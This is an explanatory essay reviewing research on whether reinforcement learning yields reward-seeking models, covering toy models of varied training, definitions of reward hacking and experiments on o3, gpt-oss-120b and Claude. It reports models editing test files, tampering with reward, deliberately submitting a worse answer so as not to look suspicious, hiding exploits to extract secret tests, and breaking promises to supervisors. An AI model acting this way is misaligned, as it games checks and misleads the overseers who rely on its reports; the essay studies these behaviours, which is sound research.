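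Schemers have one disadvantage in this comparison because they must keep track of why they are seeking reward and be ready to stop when another strategy serves their goals better. If training never calls for stopping, this reasoning goes unused and may weaken until the system simply seeks reward. Redwood Research notes in a footnote that the same could happen to influence-seekers, whose readiness to give up reward may also go unused. Developers' checks could preserve that readiness in both cases by penalizing systems that take the bait in an honest test.

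An honest test may also fail, because the system has no particular reason to believe that its developers will let it keep the reward. If the developers train against the results, the system may learn only to distrust such offers.

How a reward-seeker would behave outside training is also uncertain. If it treats every situation as possible training, it will keep behaving as it was trained to. If it accepts evidence that it has been deployed, its other motives will matter more. Redwood Research doubts that fitness-seeking would survive much reflection in either case. The concept of reward is hard to apply outside training, and a system concerned only with the present episode has little reason to preserve that concern for the future. Even a weak long-term goal might then replace it.

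### A toy model of varied training

*Physics of RL* (March 2026) uses a deliberately simplified mathematical model to examine the claim that varied tasks favour general motives. It loosely defines a reward-seeker as an AI model that habitually reasons about wanting reward across a set of environments and then acts accordingly. An environment is a kind of training task with its own way of assigning reward. The AI model may want reward for its own sake or for some other purpose, so a schemer would count as a reward-seeker while it was earning reward in training.

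The toy model divides all attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. Let p be the probability of the first kind. The reward-seeking skill is the average reward when the model reasons about reward, and the local skill is its average reward when it doesn't. Then:

expected reward = p × reward-seeking skill + (1 − p) × local skill

If the probability p that a model reasons about its reward is 1%, its reward-seeking skill is 0.6 and its local skill is 0.3, its expected reward is 0.303. The reward-seeking skill is higher by 0.3, but it raises the average by only 0.003 because the model so rarely reasons that way.

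During training, p changes according to the gap, and both skills improve with use. At first the local skill gets almost all the practice, since the model uses it 99% of the time. The toy model assumes that either skill can eventually reach a perfect score, so reasoning about reward has limited time to spread before the local skill catches up. A model could in principle finish training with a perfect score and no reasoning about reward, like a lookup table that lists a good action for every situation.

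In the simulations with a single environment, reward-seeking can win in two ways. It can start with an advantage that the local skill is slow to overcome, or start with no advantage and improve much faster than the local skill. With several environments, what the model learns in one partly carries over to the others. If all the environments are alike, the equations reduce to those for a single environment, with faster learning. Adding environments then helps whichever skill or habit transfers best.

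### A worked illustration

The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from any experiment or from *Physics of RL*. They use the replicator equation, a standard formula for natural selection, which the model's own equations resemble. It describes changes in the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p divided by 1 − p. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, and each equal advantage adds an equal amount:

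change in log-odds = rate × (reward-seeking skill − local skill)

Suppose reasoning about reward starts at 1%, which is log-odds of about −4.6. Its advantage adds 0.1 to the log-odds at every training step for 30 steps, and then the local skill catches up and the advantage vanishes. The log-odds have risen by 3 to about −1.6, so reasoning about reward ends at about 17%.

Suppose the model trains on eleven environments at once, each with the same advantage, and a fifth of each environment's update carries over to each of the others. At each step, the log-odds in every environment rise by 0.1 from its own training and 0.02 from each of the other ten, or 0.3 in all. After 30 steps they have risen by 9, to about 4.4, and the probability of reasoning about reward is about 99%.

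This result depends on the assumption that reasoning about reward transfers between environments and narrow skills don't. If narrow skills transferred equally well, the local skill would improve three times as fast and catch up after 10 steps. The gain would then be 3 again, and the extra environments would make no difference.

| Environments | Do narrow skills transfer? | Gain per step | Steps before the advantage ends | Final share of reasoning about reward |
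|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.10 | 30 | 17% |
| 4 | No | 0.16 | 30 | 55% |
| 11 | No | 0.30 | 30 | 99% |
| 11 | Yes | 0.30 | 10 | 17% |

The example also assumes that reasoning about reward helps in every environment, that its advantage stays constant until it disappears, and that updates from different environments simply add up.

When reasoning about reward starts at a lower probability, it takes more environments to pass 50%. It takes four environments from a starting probability of 1%, eight from 0.1%, and twelve from 0.01%, so each tenfold cut adds four. In *Physics of RL*, the required number also rises as the starting probability falls, but the relationship is roughly a straight line on log-log axes, so each tenfold cut multiplies the number by about the same factor.

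Further simulations in *Physics of RL* use environments that differ from one another. Each environment is a point in an abstract space, learning transfers more between nearby environments, and the starting skills are drawn at random. Reasoning about reward still becomes more likely as the number of environments grows, provided that it gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as narrow skills. The result depends mostly on these two conditions, and the mathematics cannot establish whether they hold.

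### Objections to the toy model

A reader of *Physics of RL* wanted its model to account for how much training each skill takes to learn. This partly strengthens the case for reward-seeking. If one general skill works in every environment, it takes less training than a separate skill for each, so training should favour it however rarely the policy used it at first. But the reader also suggested that reward-seeking might depend on skills specific to each environment. A coding policy that can predict exactly what its tests reward still has to write code that passes them. If reasoning about reward mostly draws on skills that the policy needs anyway, training should tend to improve those skills further rather than reinforce the reasoning.

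*Physics of RL* acknowledges that its toy model is probably unrealistic in assuming that the two skills develop separately. It suggests an improved version in which local skill also raises the reward-seeking skill, and expects this to make reward-seeking easier to learn. A reward-seeker would then no longer have to learn to code from scratch. But the improved version still leaves out the effort of reasoning about reward, so it doesn't answer the objection.

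If reasoning about reward just adds a prediction of the grader to a skill the model already has, it helps only when the grader departs from the task. In the faulty-test example, where one test in 20 is faulty, it raises average reward by at most 0.05, minus any reward lost to the extra reasoning. This advantage lasts as long as the model has no narrow habit for dealing with faulty tests, but specification gaming can become such a habit. A model that has learned to hardcode the answer whenever a test looks odd may get the full reward without reasoning about reward.

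The same reader also objected that an ability can transfer across tasks without being reward-seeking, as arithmetic does. Varied training should favour any ability that carries over, including careful reasoning and a habit of following instructions. To support a prediction about reward-seeking in particular, the toy model needs evidence that reasoning about reward transfers better than these other abilities, which may be true in some training programmes and false in others.

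Another reader asked what kind of system the model describes. He imagined a health assistant whose reward depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. It might seize control of its own reward signal, force the user to exercise on pain of death, or suggest helpful routines as its designer intended. The reply was that the toy model doesn't distinguish between these outcomes in the way he expected, and that even the helpful assistant could be a reward-seeker. The model describes systems that think about the grading process and then optimize for it. It leaves open what the system takes "reward" to mean, which could be what the grader wants, what will change the weights, or the number in a particular part of the computer's memory. A system that optimizes only for what the grader wants might never touch the reward signal. The result is therefore evidence for a broader category of system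 than Turner's reward optimizer.

*Physics of RL* presents its details as a starting point for experiments and warns against taking them too seriously. It argues that analysing existing training runs would be hopelessly difficult because too many things change at once. It instead proposes building language models in which researchers control the gap between the skills, training them on one environment and then on many, and measuring how much each skill transfers.

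### Where the model starts

The worked illustration showed how much depends on the starting probability of reasoning about reward. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, examined this dependence in July 2026. It was interested in the state of a model just before heavy reinforcement learning, after pretraining and the first rounds of fine-tuning. Its toy model gives each option a score and uses the softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. The average policy-gradient update for each option is then proportional to two quantities multiplied together:

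change in score = learning rate × π(option) × (its reward − average reward)

Because of the factor π(option), an option that the system tries more often gets more updates.

Suppose two ways of completing a task earn the same reward. Their rewards exceed the average by the same amount, so the more common one gets the larger update at every step. Geodesic proved that when the updates are small and smooth, the more common way keeps becoming more likely relative to the other, as long as there is a worse option. It calls this a rich-get-richer effect.

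Suppose a model succeeds by thinking about the user's needs 20% of the time, succeeds by thinking about the grader 10% of the time, and fails the other 70%. According to the formula, by the time failures have fallen to 1%, the first way of thinking has reached about 93% and the second about 6%. The ratio between them has grown from 2:1 to roughly 15:1, although both earn the same reward. Under the replicator equation, patterns with equal rewards would have kept their 2:1 ratio.

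The choice of equation matters just as much for a rare pattern with an advantage. If the eleven-environment illustration used the softmax rule with its other numbers unchanged, reasoning about reward would rise only from 1% to about 1.2% in 30 steps, because the system would so rarely try it. If the advantage lasted, it would eventually reach the level in the original illustration after more steps. It would stay rare if the local skill caught up first.

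Geodesic also considered a case where cheating earns more than honest work. A model can solve 80% of its tasks faithfully, so honest work earns 0.8 on average, while a form of cheating always earns 1. If the model starts out equally likely to do either, it learns to cheat. If cheating is rare at first, the model learns to do honest work and its average reward rises, but with enough further training it still learns to cheat because cheating earns more. In this example, making cheating rare at the start delays the change but doesn't prevent it, and whether the delay is long enough depends on how much training the developers do.

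Chance also affects the result. Real training estimates the average update from a limited number of attempts, so two runs from the same starting point can end differently. In simulations with small batches and large steps, runs that began equally likely to choose either of two equally rewarded options came to favour different ones, depending on what the system happened to try first. Runs differed less with larger batches and smaller steps. Runs that happened to try cheating early sometimes ended up cheating, even from a starting point where the average update led to honest work.

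Geodesic then applied the same equations to motives. It compared an aligned pattern of thought with a misaligned one that succeeds equally often in training but fails in new situations. Runs that began with different mixtures of the two had identical success rates throughout training, but only the run that started with more of the aligned pattern did well in the new situations.

The model has one task and three options, while *Physics of RL* is about what happens as the number of tasks grows. Geodesic leaves training on many tasks for later work and says its results don't prove that the same thing happens in language models. But it cites an experiment in which researchers built mixed motives into language models and reinforcement learning then produced a similar pattern.

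## What have experiments on language models shown?

By late 2025, language models were cheating on coding tests so often that people were asking Turner whether his prediction had failed. He drafted a post conceding that it partly had, but then decided that the reported cheating was different from what he had predicted, and explained why in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. People call both "reward hacking", but the models had found unintended ways to score well, while his prediction was about systems that pursue the reward signal for its own sake.

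### Two behaviours under one label

"Reward hacking" has had two meanings since at least 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, listed several causes of it. Some of the paper's examples are specification gaming, which means earning high reward by an unintended solution. A cleaning robot rewarded for each mess it cleans might make messes on purpose. Other examples are reward tampering, which means interfering with the mechanism that computes or stores the reward. A program that plays a board game might tamper with the sensor that counts its score. Amodei and colleagues thought tampering would be particularly hard to avoid.

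Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), gave the term a formal definition that covers both. They compare the true reward function, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy used in its place. Write J for the expected return of a policy. The two functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

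In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each room equally. If the robot gets reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, but the owner would prefer the other two. If it gets reward for the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms produces a disagreement like this, but random behaviour can. A robot that cleans the attic 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing earns an average reward of 0.9, while one that always cleans the kitchen earns 0. To the owner, these are worth 0.9 and 1. Skalse and colleagues proved that if every random policy is allowed, such disagreements are ruled out only when the reward and the owner's values rank all policies identically or when one of them rates all policies the same.

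This definition covers what policies score but not what they pursue, so a robot with no concept of reward can meet it. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case and consider the line between it and gaming somewhat imprecise. A designer could in principle write a reward function that penalizes tampering, as long as the state reflects the effects of tampering.

One reader of Turner's post described a case that is hard to classify. A model told to minimize a function's running time overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. The reader thought this looked more like tampering than gaming. Another replied that the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera, so the model had not changed the reward function itself. That rule is workable, but it conflicts with how Amodei and colleagues classed the 2016 board-game example. They counted interfering with the sensor as tampering,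 although the sensor is also an input.

Turner's argument also involves a difference in motive, which cuts across the difference in behaviour:

| What the model does | With no thought of reward | In order to score well |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the task as intended | Ordinary good work | Reward-seeking that looks like good work |
| Finds an unintended solution | Hardcodes test answers out of habit | Hardcodes test answers because the grader will accept them |
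| Interferes with the scoring | Edits test files out of habit | Edits test files to raise its score |

Turner claimed that the observed cases are "basically pure specification gaming". This describes the models' behaviour but leaves open whether they acted out of habit or in order to score well. He acknowledged that nobody had experimental data on models that choose actions for the reward they bring without tampering with anything.

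A reader objected that current models, such as OpenAI's reasoning model o3, already optimize for reward in a very weak sense. As he understood it, o3 will do strange new things that training never explicitly rewarded, as long as they fit its idea of solving the task, and that idea is closer to what earns reward than to what people intend. He didn't think o3 would short-circuit its reward if it could. He saw evidence against pure reward optimizers, but also evidence that training produces systems that are at least partly fitness-seekers.

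Turner could accept most of this, since his prediction was about a system's primary motive. But the objection makes "only specification gaming" a less reassuring description, because a model can game a specification in order to satisfy whatever assigns the reward. Another reader wondered whether the pass/fail rewards common in coding explain why models don't maximize reward more openly. Once the tests pass, a reward-maximizing model would gain nothing by going further.

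### Do models tamper when they can?

Turner's main evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 Anthropic experiment. The researchers tried to lead a version of Claude gradually towards modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials, even though the function was clearly broken. He concluded, as he had predicted, that the model wasn't motivated to tamper with it.

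The low rate of tampering is evidence against the idea that training automatically produces systems that take control of their reward. It is weaker evidence about motives, since a model might leave the reward function alone because it didn't notice the opportunity or expected to be caught. The few cases of tampering also don't show that it arises by itself, because the training was designed to lead up to it. The experiment is old by the standards of the field, and models have since become much better at recognizing their own situation.

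Later cases come closer to the scoring mechanism. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, collected several of them. Their study was a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. Among their cases:

- Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task. It then handed in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".
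- METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret set of tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.
- Some versions of o3 saved partway through training often looked for the grading script and read it.

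In each of these cases, the model learned something about the grader or the answers that it used, or could have used, to score better. None of the cases involved changing a stored reward. Claude Mythos Preview gave up part of its score. A system that cared only about its score would do this only if it expected to lose more by raising suspicion.

In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked a company that hosts AI models. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents' main motive was to understand how an evaluation's scorer worked. We would expect a reward-seeker to be interested in the scorer, but a system that wanted only to pass the evaluation would be too.

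Redwood Research has produced a case that is harder to call gaming. To produce models that cheat, it trained two openly available models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The training rewarded any solution that passed the tests, however the model reached it. Both models learned to edit the test files. If the tests are part of the mechanism that computes the reward, this is tampering. But explaining it doesn't require the models to desire reward. Editing the files earned reward, so the update rule made it more likely.

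### Clean outcomes, contaminated reasoning

A natural response to specification gaming is to fix the grader so that cheating never earns reward. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) tested whether this is enough. Turner, who mentored the project, had suggested that a model might learn to cheat even from perfectly graded outcomes.

They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems that each came with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong case as a special exception. The experiment had four steps:

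1. The researchers added an instruction telling the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, because otherwise it would not be rewarded. With this instruction, it cheated 28% of the time.
2. For each problem they generated ten answers and selected for honest ones, then filtered out any cheating that remained. They used another language model as a judge, and inspected the results by hand, which caught two or three cheats that the judge had missed. This left 146 honest answers.
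3. They removed the instruction from the prompts and trained the model on the honest answers, including the reasoning written before each one.
4. They tested the model on new problems of exactly the same type.

The trained model cheated significantly more often than the baseline. When the researchers kept the instruction in the training prompts instead, cheating fell, as one would expect after training on honest answers.

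The difference seems to come from the reasoning. Among the honest answers, the reasoning mentioned the test cases in half, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. One task was to return the smallest of three numbers, and a test incorrectly gave 20 as the minimum of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a special condition to get around the error, then wrote the correct program. Training on this answer reinforces both writing the correct program and considering a way around the test.

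This result fits the earlier account of the update rule, in which REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of every token in an answer by the same reward. Azarbal and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, with no reward. But fine-tuning on selected answers is much like REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for each answer kept and 0 for each one discarded, except that here the answers came from a different prompt. Turner took the result as a success for his view that reward reinforces the computations that lead to it.

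One commenter pointed out that this interpretation conflates two claims. Training on an answer clearly makes the reasoning written in it more likely, since that reasoning is part of the text. It is less clear that training strengthens the internal computation that produced the answer, because the gradient favours the easiest way to make those words more likely. The experiment tests the claim about written reasoning, but Turner's original essay was closer to the claim about internal computation. Another reader noted that researchers were discussing systems that earn reward for the wrong reasons well before 2022, and had already produced bad behaviour from perfectly labelled data.

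The result also depends on how much the model cheated before training. Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. Cheating rose in GPT-4o, but it fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot before training. In every model, training without the instruction still left more cheating than training with it. Several readers suggested training on the programs alone, with the reasoning removed, to show directly whether the reasoning is responsible. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this would be valuable. They also thought their procedure was almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

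### What does it mean when a model writes about reward?

Models sometimes write out reasoning about their graders. *Physics of RL*, the toy model of varied training described earlier, cites examples of reward-seeking reasoning that arose naturally during training. They appear in an appendix to a September 2025 paper by Apollo Research and OpenAI on training models not to scheme. The Apollo Research and OpenAI paper also reported that this training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

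In one example published by Højmark and colleagues, a user asks for an odd number, but data attached to the request shows that a grader will reward even numbers. A version of o3 from late in training explicitly sets the user's request aside and satisfies the grader. This is very close to the choice in Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, because the model gives up the task to get the score. The researchers chose the example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

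Turner argued that such statements are ambiguous. Suppose a model writes, "To get higher reward, I should do X." He listed four things this could reflect:

- Loose language, in which "reward" is shorthand for doing well, much as a student might talk about getting full marks.
- Imitation, in which the model repeats what it has read about AI systems that reason about reward.
- A means to an end, in which reward helps the model achieve some other goal.
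- A desire for reward for its own sake, which is what Turner argued against in 2022.

The sentence could be the same in all four cases, though context rules some of them out. The even number is hard to explain as loose language, because the model did badly at what the user asked and seems to have known it. The example is compatible with the other three cases.

A model's written reasoning can also be incomplete. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 from different points in training reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so at least some of those actions came without written reasoning about the grader. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't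 mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found internal representations that distinguished environments where cheating was easier from those where it was harder. When researchers suppressed the representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which shows that the representation was helping the model earn reward.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that leading models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test. The paper treats this rate as a lower bound, since a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

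### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Since a model's reasoning is unreliable evidence, Højmark and colleagues looked for a test based on behaviour. If a model wants to please its grader, it should act differently once it believes the grader wants something else. The same should hold for a model that wants to do what its users or developers intend, once it learns that they want something else.

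If the prompt states the grader's preference, models may recognize the test. One model wrote that it should side with users because that was what graders would reward. Another treated a stated grader preference as a trap. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it to predict the text of thousands of generated documents, such as news articles, internal memos and style guides, that describe a fictional world where a certain fact is true. The documents describe what people and graders prefer but never show an AI model acting on it, so that the model can't copy the behaviour.

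Most of the researchers' tests used trivial choices in programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Early versions of the experiment taught the model one preference at a time, and this failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law favored a certain style, inferred that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted the style. The researchers therefore put the preferences in conflict. In one fictional world, the grader preferred double quotes and users preferred single quotes, and in the other the preferences were swapped. They trained one copy of the model on each world and compared how often the two copies used double quotes.

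They measure the difference in log-odds, the scale used in the earlier illustration of varied training:

gap = logit(rate when the grader wants it) − logit(rate when the grader opposes it)

Here, the logit is the log-odds of a rate. A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than its rival. The log-odds scale matters when a behaviour is already very common or very rare, because the percentage then has little room to change.

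To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and then tried to recover these targets. On short programming tasks, swapping the preferences of the grader and users changed how often the grader version used one style by 81 percentage points. The method also recovered the other two targets on those tasks. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to imperfect training of that version, since gpt-oss-120b leaned towards the grader from the beginning. This is plausible, but it means a modest lean towards the grader in a new model should be treated with caution.

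Changes during one model's training are better evidence. The researchers applied the method to four versions of o3 from an experimental run with capabilities training but no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of rivals and two directions of preference. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew during training relative to every rival, including users and OpenAI's leadership. Pairs without the grader, such as users against leadership, changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two.

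They then repeated the test with honesty. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. In one fictional world, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the two are reversed. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise, and the last column converts the difference to log-odds.

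| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

Whether the late version kept its promises depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. In one transcript, it recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which an honest refusal would fail, and decided to make the promise and break it. A second test, in which a model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report, produced the same pattern.

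The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before reading any of the documents. The documents made it honest when they attributed the demand for honesty to the grader, and had little effect when they attributed it to the leadership. One explanation is that late in training the model already assumed the grader cared about finished tasks. A general emphasis on honesty in the documents can't easily explain the result, because an authority demands honesty in both worlds.

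In another transcript, the late version recalled that the grader preferred single quotes but not that the leadership preferred double quotes, and it used single quotes. It hadn't weighed the two preferences and sided with the grader. Training that makes facts about graders easier to recall would therefore also widen the measured gap. The researchers examined several alternative explanations, including better absorption of the documents and longer reasoning, and found that none accounted for the rise. But all these results come from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The run also had no safety training, so the numbers don't describe the o3 that people used.

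The method also does not show whether a model wants a high score for its own sake or in order to avoid modification, which is the question that matters most to Turner. Both kinds of model will change their behaviour when the grader's preferences change, and Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both. To separate them, researchers would need situations where a high score no longer serves any further purpose, or where accepting it would get in the way of one. In the honest test described earlier, developers try to create such a situation by offering reward for something useless, but this works only if the model believes the offer.

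### Does learning to cheat change anything else?

To test whether specification gaming is more than a collection of narrow habits, Højmark and colleagues measured whether two models that had learned to cheat in Redwood's training, for example by editing test files, had also become more likely to follow graders' preferences on matters such as quotation marks. On one style choice in short programming tasks, the grader's preference shifted gpt-oss-120b's choices by an average of 33 percentage points before the training and 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood's researchers already had the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more deeply.

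The documents never mentioned test files, so a narrow habit of editing test files can't explain the change. The cheating models seem to have learned something more general about satisfying graders. This doesn't show that ordinary training has the same effect, because Redwood's training was meant to produce models that cheat.

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) reported a related effect. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary, rewarding models for overt cheating during training also increased misaligned behaviour in situations unlike the training. They suggest that models come to treat the grader's approval as a target distinct from doing the task. Inoculation prompting, in which developers permit the cheating, partly prevents the effect, although later work found that undesirable behaviour can still appear.

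With inoculation, the model does the same kind of cheating as it does without permission, but the wider effects are smaller. This suggests that a habit of doing what it isn't supposed to do, rather than an interest in reward, may be what carries over to other tasks. Either way, Turner's distinction doesn't make the behaviour harmless, because cheating that counts as specification gaming in the coding task can still change what the model does elsewhere.

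### Turner's two predictions

Turner's first prediction is that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. The table compares the conditions he said would prove him wrong with the experiments that come closest to meeting them.

| Experiment | Chooses reward over the task? | Standard training? | Acts on the reward signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* | 8 of about 33,000 trials, by Turner's count | No, the training led towards tampering | Yes |
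| o3 versions in tests about graders | Actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts | Yes, but without safety training | Mostly no |
| Late o3 and the broken promise | No, breaking the promise completed the task | Yes, followed by training on the documents | No |
| Redwood's cheating models | Yes, they edited the tests instead of solving the problem | No, the training was meant to produce cheating | Arguably |

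None of these results refutes the prediction. The o3 result comes closest to the kind of choice Turner described, but it is below his 70% threshold, and some actions aimed at a grader also complete the task. Redwood's models show that reinforcement learning can teach a model to interfere with its tests, so whether the prediction holds now depends a good deal on what counts as standard training. Developers don't intend to train models to cheat, but they sometimes reward accepted solutions without noticing how a model got them.

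His second prediction is that nobody will show such a result to be independent of what models have read about badly behaved AI. If somebody does find a spontaneous reward optimizer, any of three kinds of evidence would prove him wrong:

- The result appears again in a model whose training text contained nothing about AI, including reinforcement learning and alignment.
- The result survives after researchers remove the stereotype of the misbehaving AI from the model by a method that earlier work has shown to be reliable.
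- A credible analysis shows that the behaviour came from reinforcement learning alone.

The experiments on o3, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 can't provide the first kind of evidence, because all three were trained on text that often discusses AI. Filtering out that discussion and training a capable model from scratch would be expensive. The other two kinds depend on distinguishing a learned stereotype from an effect of reward, and a sentence about wanting higher reward looks the same in both cases.

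## Is a trained policy an agent?

Asking whether a language model pursues reward assumes that it pursues something. Turner thought people had long made this assumption without noticing, because reinforcement learning researchers call their trained systems agents, a habit he discussed in his 2023 post *Think carefully before calling RL policies “agents”*. He used "agentic" to mean roughly that a system plans toward goals it represents internally.

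### Turner's case against the word

Turner imagined two copies of the same 48-layer language model, one trained with PPO and the other trained only to predict text from the web, and asked which was more likely to plan internally. In early 2022 he would have said the PPO copy, because throughout his doctorate he had accepted that reinforcement learning tends to create agents and supervised learning doesn't. He then asked what about PPO's weight updates would build planning into a network when text prediction wouldn't. He concluded that people give his earlier answer because of the field's vocabulary.

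Researchers were calling policies agents as early as 1995, in the first edition of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They chose the word before deep learning, and so before anyone had studied what large networks learn from reward. The name is therefore not evidence that reinforcement learning produces planning or goals.

This history is mostly accurate. Timaite and Castelle (2025) write in *Agents Without Agency* that a 1958 paper by Oliver Selfridge is often credited with bringing the word into AI, but that researchers rarely made agents an explicit subject before the 1990s. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook counted anything as an agent if it can be viewed as sensing its environment and acting on it, a definition that includes thermostats. Other definitions from the period were less neutral. Pattie Maes, who worked on software agents, wrote in 1993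 that an agent "tries to fulfill a set of goals in a complex dynamic environment". So some researchers did intend the word to imply goals, and the associations that worry Turner are not entirely accidental. But their definitions can't show that a particular network has goals.

Turner compared calling a trained policy an agent to a detective calling a suspect "criminal". The suspect may turn out to be guilty, but the detective has to investigate first. Similarly, researchers might discover that a policy looks three moves ahead and picks the move it predicts will lead to the most diamonds. Turner would then call that computation agentic.

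### Turner's evidence that reinforcement learning does produce agents

A name chosen for unrelated reasons can still be accurate, as Turner acknowledged. He listed five pieces of evidence that reinforcement learning does produce agentic systems and said how much weight he gave each:

1. Engineers use reinforcement learning for video games and robotics because it works there, and these tasks seem to call for autonomous action. He considered this weak evidence.
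2. Reinforcement learning can strengthen behaviour that people can't demonstrate, such as a simulated robot's backflip. He thought this was just a matter of providing a training signal in more situations, and not strong evidence.
3. In many of the algorithms, the policy's present behaviour determines the data it will learn from next, so a policy might build on its own tendencies over time. He called his thoughts on this vague, and again did not count it as strong evidence.
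4. A study called *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* reported that RLHF increases tendencies such as power-seeking. He had only skimmed it and thought he might end up finding it persuasive.
5. Humans and other animals seem to learn by something like reinforcement learning, and some humans are agentic some of the time. He counted this as some evidence.

The evidence from games and robotics is also weak because engineers can train a robot to imitate recordings of a human operator, and that robot acts in the world just as much as one trained by reinforcement learning. The comparison with brains shows that reinforcement learning is compatible with planning, but brains also start with a structure that evolution gave them, so we can't tell from their example how much of the planning comes from reward. Of the evidence listed, only the RLHF study compares language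 models with different amounts of RLHF, but a model's answers in a written evaluation may differ from what it does when it can act.

Turner leaned towards yes. He guessed that reinforcement learning ties together abilities a network gained in pretraining "into agentic goal pursuit". He didn't think this conclusion was automatic, or that reinforcement learning was much more dangerous than other ways of computing weight updates. He also warned that a network trained only to predict text could still seek power. He asked readers to keep these guesses separate from his main point, which was that whether RLHF makes a model more agentic is a factual question that can't be settled by observing that PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm.

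### Which part of the system is the agent?

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, reviewed the post and thought Turner had a valid point but took it too far. She noted that he hardly discusses what an agent is, and she offered two definitions.

Her definition by mechanism says that an agent learns models of its environment, uses them to plan toward a particular goal, and carries out the plans. The complete learning system fits this fairly well. It learns about its environment, at least if the algorithm is model-based, and the policy it produces is a plan that it carries out by running the policy. A policy with frozen weights meets the definition only if it can do all of this by itself. Kosoy thought it far from obvious that policies can. The recurrent network that tracked which lever was paying out does a simple version of the learning, but nothing shows that it plans.

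Under her definition by performance, an agent effectively pursues a particular goal in an unknown environment, so it has to do well in a large variety of environments. A system that keeps learning would arguably adapt to each new one, but a frozen policy may be useless outside the environment it was trained in. For example, a simulated mouse still ran to the corner after researchers moved the cheese.

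Kosoy concluded that reinforcement learning is more directly related to agency than Turner implied. Her definitions still support his practical advice, because under both of them the word "agent" fits the frozen policy less well than the learning system. They also make the textbook usage seem more sensible than he allowed, since Sutton and Barto's "agent" is the learner and decision maker together. Another reader also thought the word is best used for the policy in training together with its learning method, its exploration method and any planning algorithm.

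The word "policy" also has problems. A commenter pointed out that AlphaZero takes in a board position and uses a tree search to choose a move. Part of that search is already called the policy network, so the commenter thought calling the whole program a policy would confuse people. Another participant replied that a policy is any way of choosing actions based on the situation, with or without foresight, so the network and the search together count as a policy. This fits Sutton and Barto's definition, which says a policy may involve extensive computation such as a search. But a quick look through the AlphaZero paper didn't turn up the word used that way, and the participant admitted that this usage might be less common than expected.

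Someone else raised the case of several identical agents trained together. If ten robots run copies of one network, there are ten agents and one policy, so replacing one word with the other loses information. Others compared a stored policy to a program that nobody has started. On that view, the agent, if there is one, is the running system.

### Tests that don't depend on the name

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we may treat a system as having goals and beliefs when doing so helps us predict what it will do. He called this the intentional stance. It requires no assumptions about the system's insides, so it applies equally to people, animals and software. But this standard is easy to meet. Even a thermostat meets it, because we can predict its behavior by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees, although we can predict it just as well from its wiring.

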